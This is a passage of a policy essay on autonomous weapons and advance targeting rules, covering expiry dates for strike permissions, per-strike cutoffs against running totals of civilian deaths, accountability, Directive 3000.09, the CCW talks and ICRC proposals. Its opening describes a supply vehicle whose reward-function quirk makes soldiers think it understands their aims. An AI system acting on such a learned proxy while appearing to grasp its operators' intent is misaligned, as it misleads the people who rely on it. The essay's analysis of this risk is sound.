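They also give an example of how a machine can seem to understand more than it does. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour during training) makes it favour the most familiar radio beacon. The soldiers start to treat it like a loyal dog. Their mistake is harmless, but it would matter more if soldiers believed that an armed vehicle had grasped why they wanted to spare a village, when it had only learned to avoid a certain kind of roof.

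The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who compared orders to autonomous weapons with advance care directives, the documents in which patients record which treatments they would refuse. In both cases, the person giving the instructions may not foresee the situation in which they are applied. A patient who refused a ventilator while thinking of incurable illness may arrive at hospital with a treatable pneumonia. Doctors then have to work out what the patient meant, and they can often ask the family. A weapon that has lost its radio link can't receive clarification, so its commander should also specify what it must do when the orders don't seem to fit the situation. The safest default for an attack is usually to hold fire.

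### When the situation changes

Landmines are an extreme case of a decision made in advance. The ICRC describes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they explode without a further human decision. A soldier buries a mine to stop an enemy patrol, but it may kill a farmer twenty years later. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, therefore include limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, as well as on area, scale of use and types of target.

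The type of target matters because some judgements stay correct for longer than others. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers on Tuesday may be carrying commuters by Thursday. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That would rule out most of the difficult targets discussed so far, including the substation that supplies both a base and a city.

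Political changes are harder to anticipate when writing a rule. Suppose a government allows strikes on fuel lorries along a certain road, and two weeks later its diplomats agree to let fuel through for hospitals. The lorries carrying that fuel still match the rule. Somebody has to remember that the rule exists, find every system that applies it and change them all before the first delivery. A human driver or pilot might hear about the deal on the news even if nobody has changed the rule.

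Expiry dates would help. If permission to attack the lorries lapsed every 72 hours, an officer would have to renew it and could regularly check whether anything had changed. Renewal can become a formality too, so the order should list the assumptions behind it, such as "no fuel agreement is in force", because checking a few facts is easier than reconsidering the whole policy. Prohibitions, however, should stay in force until someone lifts them.

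### Limits on each strike and limits on the total

A cutoff value applies to one strike at a time. With a cutoff of 5, a force could carry out 1,000 strikes that each have an expected toll of five civilians, for an expected total of 5,000 deaths, and no senior officer would have to consider any of the strikes. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, the same cutoff would allow up to 1,700 expected deaths a day. Most strikes fall far below the cutoff, so a real total should be much lower, but the cutoff doesn't guarantee that.

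A cutoff also gives planners an incentive to keep their estimates just under it. A planner whose estimate comes to six may look for a reason to make it five, or may split one attack on a compound into two with an expected toll of three each. A second look can lead the planner to choose a smaller bomb, which is useful, but it is dangerous if it only lowers the recorded numbers. An inquiry could check whether suspiciously many estimates are exactly five.

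The obvious remedy is to keep a running total of expected deaths, which software is well suited to do. Each strike would add to the total, and when it reached, say, 50, a senior commander would have to review the campaign before it continued. The commander could then ask whether the results so far are worth the deaths so far, which nobody asks about a single strike.

A running total has the same weakness as a stated rate of exchange, because staff may treat 50 deaths as the number they are allowed to cause. It also relies on estimates. The strike on the school at Minab might have added almost nothing to the count, since the planners' data showed a military building. The count should therefore include deaths that investigators confirm afterwards, even though this takes longer. If confirmed deaths are three times the estimates, the limits that depend on those estimates are in effect allowing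 more deaths than intended.

### Who answers for a setting

Deciding in advance spreads responsibility over more people. The operators at the screen did not choose the threshold, and the engineer who entered it may never have seen the road. Santoro accepts this and argues that everyone in the chain is accountable, though to different degrees. Military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. On the same principle, an engineer who followed good procedures bears less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault, and a procurement officer who carried out the checks bears less than one who skipped them.

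This principle is sensible but would be hard to enforce. Military courts don't normally have authority over a software engineer in a company's office in the home country. The people in the chain can also blame one another. The commander can say the engineer chose the default, and the engineer can say the commander was free to change it. Hepworth and colleagues assign accountability to the military unit as a whole, which carries a similar risk because a bereaved family can't question a whole unit.

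This would be easier if one person answered for the trade-off and another for whether the software achieves it. In the vehicle example, a named commander could sign a statement accepting 38 more wrongly flagged vehicles to catch 10 more hostile ones. An engineer could certify that the software wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of harmless vehicles on roads like that one. If the real rate turned out to be 12 per cent, the software would flag 114 harmless vehicles instead of 48, and investigators would know to start with the certificate. If the rate was 5 per cent, as certified, the commander would have to defend the trade-off.

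Public rules for the companies are still at an early stage. Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, planned a forum in October whose tasks include writing voluntary guidelines for firms that design military AI.

### What official texts require

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Santoro points out that it doesn't demand a human in the loop for every use of force, or specify when people must exercise their judgement. A carefully chosen threshold could therefore count as human judgement. Just Security discussed a 90-day deadline for updating the directive in July. That deadline has since passed, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

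The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines. Its expert group has moved away from "meaningful human control" and, according to Hepworth and colleagues, now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase leaves room for decisions made in advance, since the right kind of control can vary with the situation. By July 2026 the group had a draft that listed specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. The ICRC urged states to keep that level of detail.

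They have not turned it into law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the expert group's final report of September as heavily watered down. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Decisions there need consensus, so the majority of states, which wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, kept weakening the text in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

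The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". As of December 2026, the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" discussed in the talks is not a legal requirement.

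The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked for the most. In a 2026 advocacy paper, it proposes banning only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In its August working paper, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. After the Geneva conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council in a statement whose published title called for hostilities to stay within the limits of human control.

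These texts mostly concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The ICRC's 2025 position paper explicitly excludes decision-support systems, and the American directive barely addresses them. If Maven ranks a house first and an officer approves the strike within seconds, the officer must still obey the general laws of war, but no treaty specifies how long the officer should spend deciding.

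The ICRC's separate advice on such software, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, is more demanding. It asks armed forces to leave people enough time to deliberate, and to make sure users can understand a recommendation, challenge it and compare it with another source. It also warns that an attacker who relies on a single system's output to judge whether a target is lawful is unlikely to have met the duty to consider all available information. Limits set in advance can reduce the number of decisions that need this scrutiny, but an officer still has to check that the building on the screen matches its description in the record.
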